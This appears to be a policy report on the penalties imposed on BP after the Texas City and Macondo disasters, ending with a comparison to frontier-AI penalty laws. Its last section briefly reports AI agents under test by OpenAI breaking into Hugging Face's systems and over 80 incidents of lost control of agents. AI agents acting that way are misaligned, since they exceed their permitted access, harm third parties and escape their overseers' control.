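| | 2007 pleas | 2012 plea |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years each | Five years, the maximum |
| Safety duties | Texas City: agreements with OSHA and the state. Alaska: three benchmarks for ending probation early | Detailed rules for deepwater drilling in the Gulf |
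| Monitors | Victims asked for one at Texas City, but the plea did not include it | One for process safety and one for ethics |
| Checks on compliance | Texas City: OSHA, with a consultant who relied mostly on BP's data | Independent auditor, reporting to the probation office, the government and BP |
| Response to a failure | Texas City: prosecutors could return to court | Same, but BP must also propose a remedy within 30 days |
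| Parent company's guarantee | Victims asked for one at Texas City, but the plea did not include it | BP p.l.c. as secondary guarantor |

BP paid for the monitors, but the Justice Department had to approve them. The monitors would report any possible violation of the law or of probation to prosecutors and the probation office. This arrangement addressed the Texas City victims' main complaint.

Many of the safety duties matched specific failures at Macondo. BP had to assess whether the people supervising its deepwater wells were competent, and have experts approve certain cement designs. It had to fit blowout preventers with a minimum number of pipe-cutting blades and hire outsiders to verify the testing of the preventers. It also had to run a center that monitored drilling in real time and give the offshore regulator access to it. Safety audits covered the rigs BP hired, which its own studies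 of major accident risks had left out before the blowout.

Some of these duties were not new. BP had announced voluntary standards for its Gulf wells in July 2011, and it told the court that it already required outside checks on blowout preventers and extra cutting blades. The plea mainly made those measures harder for BP to drop. The detailed rules were closely tailored to the last accident and did not apply to BP's refineries.

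### The company-wide suspension

On 28 November 2012, EPA suspended BP from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity" (EPA, *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government*, 2012). The order covered the London parent and 21 subsidiaries, and it came hours before the government sold new drilling leases in the Gulf (Lustgarten, *Latest Sanction Against BP Goes Beyond Gulf Spill*, 2012). BP said it had not planned to bid on them. The government had granted BP more than 50 new Gulf leases in the two and a half years since the blowout.

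The suspension did not affect existing contracts or leases, so BP kept drilling. Some earlier estimates of what exclusion would cost BP therefore look too high. In May 2010 ProPublica mentioned the $16 billion a year that BP earned from US oil and gas, but most of that came from wells BP could keep operating unless the government also cancelled its leases.

After EPA renewed BP's suspension in July 2013, BP sued to have it lifted, and the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups supported BP in court. The Chamber argued that the exclusion was unlawful and unprecedented (*BP Exploration & Production Inc. et al. v. Gina McCarthy*, U.S. Chamber of Commerce). In November EPA proposed turning the suspension into a longer debarment. The two sides settled on 13 March 2014, before a judge had ruled on the dispute. BP dropped its lawsuit and could again bid for contracts and leases, just before a sale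 covering more than 40 million acres of the Gulf, PBS reported. By then 25 BP entities were suspended, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014).

The agreement ran for five years and fixed several weaknesses in BP's earlier settlements. It covered BP's US businesses generally, and BP p.l.c. guaranteed their compliance. An independent auditor reported to EPA. If BP rejected a recommendation from the ethics monitor and they could not resolve the disagreement, EPA would decide. OSHA had no such power under its 2005 agreement with BP. The new agreement also settled the exclusions at Prudhoe Bay and Texas City. The Prudhoe Bay exclusion had lasted six years, more than two of them after BP's probation there ended.

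BP reached an agreement with EPA, as Pascal had wanted, but only after it lost access to new business across the government. In 2009 it could wait because it was winning more military fuel contracts than anyone else. The comparison is imperfect, since BP also had new leaders in 2014 and had just admitted to manslaughter.

### The 2015 civil settlement

In July 2015 BP agreed to pay nearly $19 billion to settle civil claims by the federal government and the states, according to an update to ProPublica's 2010 investigation. That was almost five times the criminal payment. The settlement included a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion, or about $1,700 for each barrel that the court found had entered the Gulf. This was about 40 percent of the maximum that the finding of gross negligence allowed. The rest mostly compensated governments for environmental and economic damage.

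### What happened to the employees

Prosecutors told the court in January 2013 that holding individuals criminally accountable was a powerful way to make organizations obey the law. None of the four BP employees they had charged went to prison.

| Employee | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kaluza, well site leader | Manslaughter; negligent discharge of oil | Manslaughter case collapsed; jury acquitted him of the oil charge in 2016 |
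| Donald Vidrine, well site leader | Manslaughter; negligent discharge of oil | Manslaughter case collapsed; pleaded guilty to the oil charge and got 10 months' probation |
| David Rainey, vice president | Obstruction of Congress; false statements | Judge dismissed the first charge; jury acquitted him of the second in 2015 |
| Kurt Mix, engineer | Obstruction of justice, for deleting messages about the spill | Judge threw out his conviction; pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and got six months' probation |

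The manslaughter case failed largely on a point of law. Prosecutors had used a law on deaths caused by negligence aboard ships, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not cover well site leaders, who supervised drilling but did not run the vessel. Prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges that December.

BP had pleaded guilty to manslaughter for what Kaluza and Vidrine did, and to obstructing Congress for what Rainey did, but none of the three was convicted of those crimes. A company can accept a doubtful charge as part of a wider settlement, even when a person facing prison would have good reason to fight it.

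In *How Criminal Law Can Help Save the Environment*, the law professor Rena Steinzor (2016) argues that prosecuting senior executives can deter violations when regulators are too weak to prevent them, but she still regards strong regulation as the better choice. The BP prosecutions did not really test this idea, because Kaluza and Vidrine were supervisors on the rig. BP's onshore staff had made most of the decisions that increased the risk, and prosecutors did not charge anyone over the budgets and targets set higher up in the company.

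### BP's record since the plea

In the ten years after the plea agreement, BP did not have another accident on the scale of Macondo. This is weak evidence that the penalties worked, because such accidents are rare. A company that averaged one such blowout every 30 years would still have about a 72 percent chance of going ten years without one. If better safety halved the risk, the chance would rise to about 85 percent, so ten years without a blowout would be likely with or without the improvement.

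BP also sold some of its most troubled sites. Marathon Petroleum bought the Texas City refinery on 1 February 2013, and Hilcorp took over BP's Alaska oil fields in 2020. The safety records of those sites after the sales do not show whether BP improved.

The worst later accident at a US refinery run by BP was at Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. BP owned half of the refinery, and the Canadian company Cenovus owned the other half. Liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, had reached a drum meant for gas. Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining it onto the ground when the vapor caught fire and killed them. As at Texas City in 2005, liquid had ended up where it should not have been, and workers released it into the open.

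OSHA proposed $156,250 in penalties, equal to ten serious citations at that year's maximum of $15,625. In 2006, it had fined BP $2.4 million for safety violations at its Ohio refinery, although no comparable accident had occurred. Before the fire, BP had agreed to sell its half of the refinery to Cenovus, and it completed the sale in February 2023.

The Toledo fire shows that BP could still have a fatal process safety failure after years of penalties and promises. It is weaker evidence about whether the Gulf probation worked, because that probation did not cover refineries and was due to end in January 2018. The EPA agreement ran out in March 2019. Better evidence on the probation would be how often BP's Gulf wells had kicks, how quickly crews responded, and what the monitors found.

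In 2023 BP also settled a federal air pollution case over its refinery at Whiting, Indiana, which it owned and ran alone. The government alleged that BP had mishandled benzene, a toxic chemical, and other emissions from the plant's wastewater. BP agreed to install new equipment, spend $5 million to reduce diesel pollution nearby, and pay $40 million in penalties, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. BP Products North America*. Because the case did not involve an accident, it is weak evidence about the risk of an explosion.

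About $8.6 million of the Whiting penalty was for violating an earlier court-approved settlement. BP had again broken an agreement with a regulator, but this one specified in advance what BP would owe for a breach.

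## Whether harsher penalties would have prevented the blowout

BP paid almost all of its penalty money after the blowout, but equally heavy fines a few years earlier probably would not have prevented it. BP already stood to lose tens of billions of dollars if a deepwater well blew out, far more than any regulator was threatening, and its engineers still skipped precautions that would have taken only hours. Outside checks on BP's Gulf business had a better chance of preventing the blowout. Personal penalties for executives might also have helped, but the case for them is less certain than their supporters suggest.

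### How a company weighs a precaution

The economic model of deterrence starts with a company that wants to maximize its profit. The company takes a precaution if it costs less than the losses and fines it can expect to avoid:

C < (Δp × L) + (q × F)

C is the cost of the precaution, including lost working time. Δp is how much the precaution lowers the probability of an accident, and L is what the accident would cost the company in damages, cleanup, penalties and lost business. The precaution therefore reduces the company's expected loss (the probability of an accident times its cost) by Δp times L. F is the fine for skipping the precaution, and q is the chance that a regulator notices the omission and imposes the fine.

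Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, adds that an inspector makes the company pay for the repair as well as the fine, so skipping it saves money only if nobody comes. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 more than it saves the company in avoided injuries, and the chance of an inspection is 5 percent. The smallest fine that makes the repair worthwhile is then:

F = (1 − q) ÷ q × net cost = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 × $100,000 = $1.9 million

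Watson's draft prints the fraction upside down, but this version follows from the condition that comes before it.

OSHA's maximum fine for a willful violation was $70,000. Facing that fine, the company would make the repair only if it thought the chance of an inspection was at least 59 percent, but OSHA had done only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City before the explosion. So the complaint that fines were too small is well founded for repairs that lose a company money.

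Other precautions cost so little, compared with the accident they prevent, that taking them is in a company's interest even without a fine. Watson's model allows for companies that misjudge the costs and benefits and leave even profitable repairs undone. BP's decisions at Macondo look more like this kind of mistake.

### BP's fines, profits and other losses

The table shows how long BP would have needed to earn various sums at its 2005 rate of profit, $22.6 billion a year.

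| What BP paid or expected to pay | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore fines, 1998–2007 | Under $580,000 | Under 14 minutes |
| US safety and environmental penalties settled before the blowout | About $98 million | About 38 hours |
| Civil claims over Texas City | $1.6 billion | 26 days |
| Gulf disaster, BP's estimate at the time of its 2012 plea | $42 billion | 22 months |

The penalties after BP's convictions also came with maintenance commitments, which the journalist Abrahm Lustgarten, writing for ProPublica, put at $800 million or more, several times the fines.

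Lustgarten compared BP's payments with its profits and concluded that "Fines just don't matter." BP made $26 billion in 2011, the year after the spill. But a company's wealth does not appear in the formula. A rich company that pays a $50 million fine to avoid a $5 million repair still loses $45 million. Wealth matters more if a fine is meant to get the attention of directors, who may not notice a sum the company earns in a day.

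The $1.6 billion in civil claims is a better measure of what BP had at stake. According to ProPublica, BP had declined to spend $150,000 to fix part of the Texas City system that released the fuel. The civil claims alone would have justified that expense if the fix lowered the chance of the explosion by about 1 in 10,700. BP's internal documents also valued a human life at $10 million, which puts the 15 deaths at $150 million, three times the later criminal fine. BP had good financial reasons to fix the system before anyone fined the company, and it either did not do the calculation or badly underestimated the risk.

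### A worked example

The same arithmetic works for a deepwater well. The figures here are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk at Macondo. Suppose that a blowout would cost the company $60 billion, and that a precaution lowers its probability by 1 in 10,000:

$60 billion × 1/10,000 = $6 million

The company should be willing to pay up to $6 million for the precaution. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

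| Assumption | Value of the precaution to the company |
|---|---|
| A blowout costs $60 billion | $6,000,000 |
| Same, plus a 10 percent chance of a $45,000 fine for skipping the precaution | $6,004,500 |
| Same, with the fine raised tenfold to $450,000 | $6,045,000 |
| Managers expect a blowout to cost $8 billion | $800,000 |
| The law caps the company's total liability at $75 million | $7,500 |
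| Managers expect a blowout to cost $3 million | $300 |
| Managers think a blowout is impossible | $0 |

The $45,000 fine was the average for offshore violations. Raising it tenfold adds less than 1 percent to the value of the precaution if managers already take the risk seriously. The increase matters more if they think a blowout is impossible, because the expected fine, which rises from $4,500 to $45,000, is then their only reason to take the precaution. But fines can only enforce rules that exist, and no federal rule told BP how to carry out or interpret the negative-pressure test, so no increase in fines would have changed how the crew read it.

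The $8 billion is roughly what Exxon paid after the Exxon Valdez spill, by Lustgarten's figures. A manager who treated that as the worst possible case would have undervalued the precaution by more than $5 million. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, explain that disaster losses are "fat-tailed", meaning the largest can easily be three or even ten times the second largest, so past accidents are a poor guide to the next one. Macondo's planners were much further off, because they expected losing control of the well to cost $1 million to $3 million. At $3 million, the precaution is worth $300.

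A day's delay to investigate the strange pressure-test readings would have cost about $1 million, at the top of the usual range for running an offshore facility. With $60 billion at stake, the delay was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a blowout by 1 in 60,000. If a harsher law had doubled the loss to $120 billion, that threshold would have fallen to 1 in 120,000. But the crew already had a reading of 1,400 psi on the drill pipe that only a leak could explain, so it is hard to believe that the lower threshold would have changed anyone's mind that evening.

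People are bad at this kind of calculation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser write that a 10 percent risk may count for only 1.2 times as much as a 5 percent risk in people's decisions, when it should count for twice as much. With much smaller risks, people may hardly notice a tenfold reduction.

### The $75 million cap

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company responsible for an offshore spill must pay for economic and environmental damage even if it was careful, a rule known as strict liability. But the act limits these damages to $75 million. The cap does not limit cleanup costs or the separate penalties under the Clean Water Act, so the $7,500 in the table exaggerates the cap's effect. The cap also does not apply if the company was grossly negligent, committed willful misconduct or broke a federal safety, construction or operating rule.

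BP waived the $75 million liability cap in June 2010, under heavy political pressure. *Transversal Harm, Regulation, and the Tolerance of Oil Disasters* (Kotsakis and Boukli, 2022) reports that the court later found BP had broken federal rules, which would have removed the cap anyway. A company planning a well could not have known that the cap would not apply, and it might have hoped to pay only that amount. But Macondo's planners were thinking of a few million dollars, so they would have underestimated the danger even without a cap.

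Bankruptcy is a more serious limit for smaller companies. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay more than that, so the precaution in the example is worth at most $100,000 to it. Drillers usually had to show only that they could cover $10 million to $35 million.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser would abolish the cap and let companies drill in deep water only if they could pay for a disaster of about $20 billion. Each company would also pay an annual tax for the harm it might cause beyond its means. If a well had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing more than $20 billion in losses, and such a disaster would cost $50 billion on average, the tax would be:

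1/1,000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion) = $30 million a year

The tax has an advantage over any penalty that follows an accident, because managers have to pay it even if they are sure that nothing will go wrong. But it would have done less to change the behavior of BP, which was rich enough to pay for nearly all the damage it caused and which, Viscusi and Zeckhauser write, had "fierce incentives" to get things right. The tax also encourages precautions only if it falls when a company runs a well more safely. Someone in government would have to judge how safe each well was, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that the government will ever have enough experts to do this.

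### Whether the fines were too small

David Uhlmann, the former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, thought the Texas City prosecution succeeded on its own terms, but that the $50 million fine "wasn't enough to deter the company as a whole". In Frontline's *Interview David Uhlmann*, recorded in August 2010, he blamed the law that limits a criminal fine to twice the gain or loss. He said gain and loss are easy to measure in a price-fixing case but mean little when the harm is to an ecosystem or a human life. He also doubted that any fine alone could change a company worth more than $100 billion.

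The best argument for a much larger fine in 2007 is that it might have made BP's directors ask whether their drilling business had the same problems as their refineries. The direct effect would have fallen on people outside the drilling business because, as Uhlmann pointed out, BP's subsidiaries had different managers and compliance programs. The $4 billion plea in 2012 doesn't show whether a larger fine alone would have worked, since it came with monitors, detailed drilling rules and a ban on new federal contracts.

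Some legal scholars doubt that punishment can do much about accidents on this scale. Legal Planet's *Reflections on the BP Disaster and Today's Bhopal Criminal Verdict* (2010) responded to Uhlmann's hopes for a prosecution by arguing that penalties for the most damaging environmental crimes often seem neither to deter offenders nor to compensate victims.

Scholars disagree about whether to rely on liability or regulation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer liability because a company knows far more about its own wells than a regulator does, and because regulators tend to address the last accident. Steinzor argues that lawsuits are much better at compensating people for harm than at preventing it, which is why Congress passed environmental laws. Macondo gives each side some support. BP expected to bear most of the cost of a disaster and still had one, which is consistent with Steinzor's argument.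 But the fatal mistake was a technical judgment that MMS had no rule for and would have struggled to assess, which supports Viscusi and Zeckhauser's point about what regulators know.

### Punishing managers instead of the company

A manager who decides against spending $1 million gets credit for the saving this year. If the company later loses $60 billion as a result, the loss falls mainly on shareholders. This is the strongest reason to punish individuals. William Miller, a former EPA investigator who worked on the Texas City case, told Lustgarten that without personal accountability, fines become just another cost of doing business. The Center for Progressive Reform's *BP Spill* makes a similar point about BP's executives in London, who seem to have been little affected by the earlier guilty pleas.

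Uhlmann agreed that prison is the best way to change how a company behaves, and he had sent executives there. As a trial lawyer in the 1990s, he prosecuted a senior vice president of John Morrell & Co. The man would ask "Who's going to jail this month?" as he signed monthly reports that the company was meeting its water pollution limits, when it was exceeding them 30 or 40 times over.

It was harder to hold any one person responsible for BP's accidents. Uhlmann explained that to convict a manager, prosecutors have to show that he knew specifically what was going on, and that he either took part or failed to stop it when he could have. General warnings are not enough. A report in early 2005 had predicted that the Texas City refinery would kill someone within 12 to 18 months, and the refinery's manager took photographs of dead and injured workers to London. Such warnings might persuade a jury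 that executives were irresponsible, but not that they knew what would happen in the isomerization unit. Lustgarten conceded that industrial disasters usually result from many small decisions by many people, which makes it almost impossible to blame one manager for one bad decision.

That leaves charging the people closest to the accident. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Uhlmann on BP, Manslaughter, and the Case Against Deferred Prosecution*, Uhlmann said this might be unfair if the real causes were poor training and mismanagement. The threat of prison is also unlikely to deter people who think there is no danger, as the well site leaders apparently did. They were on the rig when they accepted the pressure test, so they were risking their own lives on the result.

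Personal penalties would have a better chance of deterring the executives who set budgets and bonuses, because they make their decisions over months and receive written warnings. Prosecutors would need a law that held executives responsible for ignoring such warnings, without requiring proof that they knew about a particular valve or well. Steinzor also sees these prosecutions as a way to show where society draws the line between right and wrong. That may be worth doing even if they deter few executives.

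### Learning, checking and delay

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who wrote a book about each accident, gives the fullest account of BP as a company that failed to learn. His account fits the evidence from the Gulf, where managers had barely started using the safety rules that BP wrote after Texas City. But people learn faster when they have an incentive to, and BP's Gulf managers had targets for cost and drilling speed but none for finishing the risk study of the Deepwater Horizon. BP's failure to learn was therefore partly a result of its internal incentives. An outside authority could have changed those incentives by requiring the study and setting a deadline.

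The offshore regulator could not do this with only a few dozen inspectors for thousands of Gulf facilities. Flournoy and colleagues point out that MMS had 10 inspectors for just 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. The agency's budget grew by only 7.2 percent between 1992 and 2005, while companies moved into much deeper water.

In the simple formula, doubling the chance of an inspection has the same effect as doubling the fine. In practice, inspectors can also order repairs before anyone gets hurt, and their visits remind managers of dangers they may have stopped thinking about. More of the same two-hour visits would still have missed the problems at Macondo. MMS needed people who could question a drilling procedure, and those people could earn more in the oil industry. But a non-specialist could have checked whether BP had done its own risk study.

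Punishment also came late. The Center for Public Integrity reported in May 2010 that BP was contesting both the $87 million penalty at Texas City and the $3 million one in Ohio. SEJ's *Safety Risks Underscored by Violations at ExxonMobil Refinery* summarizes the same investigators' wider complaint that refiners can put off repairs while they spend long periods appealing small fines. In the criminal case, the judge approved the plea almost four years after the Texas City explosion.

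Faster penalties alone would not have been enough. OSHA settled its first large penalty within six months of the Texas City explosion, and BP paid in full without changing how it drilled. Even if BP had paid the $87 million on the day OSHA proposed it, the company would have had less than six months to apply the lesson in the Gulf before the blowout. The delay in checking BP's progress was more damaging, since OSHA did not begin its comprehensive follow-up inspection until May 2009. An earlier inspection could have shown BP's directors by 2007 or 2008 that the company was not keeping its safety promises.

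Of the harsher measures that officials considered before April 2010, extra oversight of BP's Gulf operations was the most likely to have prevented the blowout. An EPA lawyer was seeking this oversight in 2009, under the threat of excluding BP from federal contracts. It might still have failed, because it would have depended on what the overseers chose to examine.

### What studies of inspections and penalties have found

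Most research on workplace penalties concerns OSHA, and it measures ordinary injuries or business results, not explosions. Watson's study, the newest, compares plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker later employed about 5 percent more people than the unfined plants and were half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines employed about 1 percent fewer people than the unfined plants and were 70 percent more likely to close. Watson's explanation is that low fines tend to go with hazards that are cheap to fix, and that some of these repairs pay for themselves. The average fine was only about $5,000, so the results are weak evidence of what penalties in the millions would do.

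*Exploring the differences between violations and accidents*, a study of 9,004 US manufacturing plants from 2016 to 2020, suggests that inspecting more workplaces may do more good than raising penalties. Inspections appear to work by drawing managers' attention to safety. A violation is a weak signal unless it is repeated.

*Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) is the most relevant study for BP. It tests whether an inspection at one site makes a company's other sites safer. OSHA kept lists of workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not inspect them all, software chose some at random. This let the researchers compare the sister sites of chosen workplaces with those of workplaces that were eligible but not chosen, using data from 2001 to 2010.

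One additional inspection reduced the rate of injuries that kept people off work by 2.2 percent at the company's other sites over the next four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region. The effect was no stronger at sites in the same industry, and the researchers detected no effect on other companies.

So enforcement at one site can make a company's other sites safer, but the average effect is small. It was probably even weaker between BP's refineries and its rigs. Managers may respond to an inspection at a sister site because they expect to be next, and OSHA's policies encouraged this expectation. From 2003, after finding a grave hazard at one site, OSHA gave priority to inspecting the company's others. It could also treat a violation as a repeat offense if the company had broken the same rule at another site in the previous three years. But MMS inspected the rigs, so an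 OSHA inspection at Texas City gave Gulf managers no reason to expect one.

Older research had similar findings. According to Claims Journal, a 2015 review by the Institute for Work and Health found strong evidence that citations with penalties reduce injuries, but mixed evidence that the general threat of an inspection does. BP's record is similar. The refinery that OSHA penalized became safer in important ways, while the drilling business, which only saw another part of the company penalized, changed little.

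*OSHA saves lives and jobs* (Michaels, 2012), written by the head of OSHA, publicized a study in *Science* that found a 9.4 percent drop in injury claims in the four years after a random inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the researchers matched 409 randomly inspected companies in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. All the companies had a single site, so the study could not show whether the benefits of an inspection spread to a company's other sites.

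Penalties may have less effect at large workplaces. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) recall that in their earlier work on factories between 1992 and 1998, inspections with penalties had a preventive effect at smaller sites but none at those with more than 250 workers. Texas City was far larger. The randomized research also covered workplaces that OSHA had chosen for their high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* puts those rates at two to four times the US average, while the rate at Texas City before the explosion was a third of its industry's average. A penalty that prevents falls and cuts may have no effect on the chance of a blowout, and blowouts are too rare for this kind of study to measure such an effect.

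### BP's share of refinery violations

Less than a month after the blowout, the Center for Public Integrity reported that two BP refineries accounted for 97 percent of the willful violations OSHA had found in the refining industry between June 2007 and February 2010. Senator Al Franken cited the figure repeatedly at a hearing, according to the Center's *Sen. Franken asks BP to explain OSHA violations*. Many people have since used the figure as evidence that BP was uniquely dangerous.

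The percentage is correct, since 829 of 851 is 97.4 percent. The 829 is harder to reconcile with OSHA's own announcements, which list 439 new willful violations at Texas City and, as ISHN's *OSHA hammers BP again* (2010) reports, 42 at the Ohio refinery, for a total of 481. The 270 failure-to-abate notices may account for most of the difference. But even if the true number was 481, BP's share would be about 96 percent, because all other refiners together had only 22.

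OSHA's counting method matters more. It classed 760 of BP's 829 willful violations as "egregious", which let it count each instance separately. Without those, BP had 69 willful violations, still at least three quarters of the total. BP had 33 less serious violations, fewer than Sunoco (119), ConocoPhillips (115) and Citgo (99).

OSHA also inspected BP much more closely than other refiners. According to a former Chemical Safety Board investigator, it spent six months at Texas City checking compliance with an agreement that no other refiner had signed, while its national program examined one or two units at each refinery. Twelve refineries were still waiting for an inspection, and another 23 were exempt because they had joined a voluntary safety program. The figures were also only allegations, and few of the Texas City citations were still classified as "willful" after BP settled them.

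The count is good evidence that BP had left known hazards in place at two refineries, but much weaker evidence of which company was most likely to have a disaster. In October 2008, regulators in Washington state cited Tesoro's refinery at Anacortes for 17 serious violations, then dropped 14 of them and cut the penalty from $85,700 to $12,250. On 2 April 2010, 18 days before the Gulf blowout, a fire there killed seven workers.

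### The problem of judging from one disaster

BP's penalties are famous because a disaster followed them. Far fewer people study companies that paid similar fines, made repairs and had no major accident, so the best-known cases make penalties look less effective than they are.

If regulators penalized 100 companies that each had a 10 percent chance of a disaster over the next ten years, and the penalties halved that chance, five disasters would still happen on average. Each would look like proof that penalties do not work, and nobody could identify the roughly five companies that avoided a disaster because of the penalties.

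Hindsight makes the warnings before the blowout seem more obvious than they did at the time, and it can make an ordinary budget cut look like a cause. Transocean and Halliburton also made serious mistakes at Macondo, and they did not have BP's history of refinery and pipeline penalties, so that history cannot fully explain the blowout.

The probation terms in BP's 2007 plea deals did not cover its Gulf subsidiary, which would have been a weakness even if the well had never blown out. But to learn how often penalties fail in general, researchers would have to list penalized companies before knowing which ones had accidents, then compare them with similar companies that had escaped punishment. BP might well be an outlier on that list. Uhlmann told Frontline that most companies reform after a criminal prosecution and never face another, and that a repeat offender like BP was somewhat unusual.

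## What the BP case shows about penalties for AI developers

Governments have recently written laws with penalties specifically for developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. These laws avoid some weaknesses of BP's penalties and repeat others. The comparisons with BP below are this report's inferences, not findings by regulators, courts or the laws' drafters.

### The penalties in AI law

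The EU's AI Act has the highest maximum fine. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Turnover means sales, not profit, so a company that loses money can still owe a large fine. For providers with more than €500 million in annual sales, the 3 percent limit applies, so the maximum rises with sales.

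The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also fine a provider for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

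California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. According to another law firm, Morrison Foerster, the state can punish developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement that violates the law, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

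New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators cut both amounts by 90 percent and delayed enforcement until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

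| Law | Maximum fine | Date enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

BP's accounts give an idea of how large the EU ceiling could be. The group's sales were about $361 billion in 2008 and $239 billion in 2009. Because the AI Act uses the previous year's turnover, a similar rule for oil companies would have set these limits:

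Fine in 2009: 3% × $361 billion = $10.8 billion

Fine in 2010: 3% × $239 billion = $7.2 billion

The 2009 limit is more than 120 times the $87.4 million that OSHA proposed for Texas City that October. Both figures assume that the rule would count the whole group's sales. They would be lower if it counted only the sales of the subsidiary that broke the law.

### Low ceilings

OSHA and the offshore regulator, MMS, could impose only fixed fines that meant little to a company of BP's size. California and New York have also chosen fixed amounts for AI developers. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million. To reach that total, California would have to prove 300 violations and win the maximum fine of $1 million for each. Even for a developer that only just meets both states' revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual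 revenue.

A low maximum penalty per violation can still produce a large total if a court counts enough violations, as OSHA's penalties at Texas City showed. California's current case against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may also depend on how many violations are counted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

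OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. If the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement, one million customers would raise the maximum penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The range is so wide that neither the company nor the public can tell from the law how much the alleged conduct might cost.

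Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those profits could be far larger than the fines, but the amount may be hard to establish. At Texas City, prosecutors struggled to show how much BP had saved by neglecting a single refinery unit, even though they could look up the price of a new flare. To work out the profit from a poorly monitored AI experiment, the state would have to trace how the experiment contributed to a later product.

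Low maximum fines have a reasonable defense. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put laws like SB 53 into practice, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform future policy. On this view, a million-dollar fine only has to get companies to file honest reports. A fine that size may be enough for routine paperwork, but it is less likely to be enough for an embarrassing incident whose disclosure could delay a profitable product, because hiding the incident could save the company much more than $1 million.

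The Commission may charge developers far less than the maximum fine, as MMS often did with offshore operators. Even a fine of billions might not have changed BP's decisions at Macondo, because its engineers misjudged the danger. The EU's turnover rule removes one weakness of BP's penalties, but its effect will depend on whether developers recognize the risks they are taking and expect the Commission to act.

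### Records split between subsidiaries and agencies

When the court sentenced BP Products for the Texas City explosion, it treated the company as a first offender because other BP subsidiaries had committed the earlier crimes. Prosecutors never charged BP's parent company in London. California has avoided part of this problem by suing both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC.

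SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold, and New York now uses the same approach (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares the same controlling owner (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries.

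But a law can add up affiliates' revenue without adding up their violations. New York's maximum penalty triples after a first violation, which is a simple form of graduated sanction. To apply it to a group like BP, a court would have to decide whether one affiliate's violation counts against another. It might also have to decide whether a violation in California counts. If neither does, a developer could break similar rules several times and still face only the first-violation maximum in New York.

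Responsibility for AI is also spread among many authorities. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. New York has an attorney general and a new office, and the European Commission has its AI Office. At least eight states are separately suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, Boone reports. A coalition of attorneys general also pressed the company for information about the July break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

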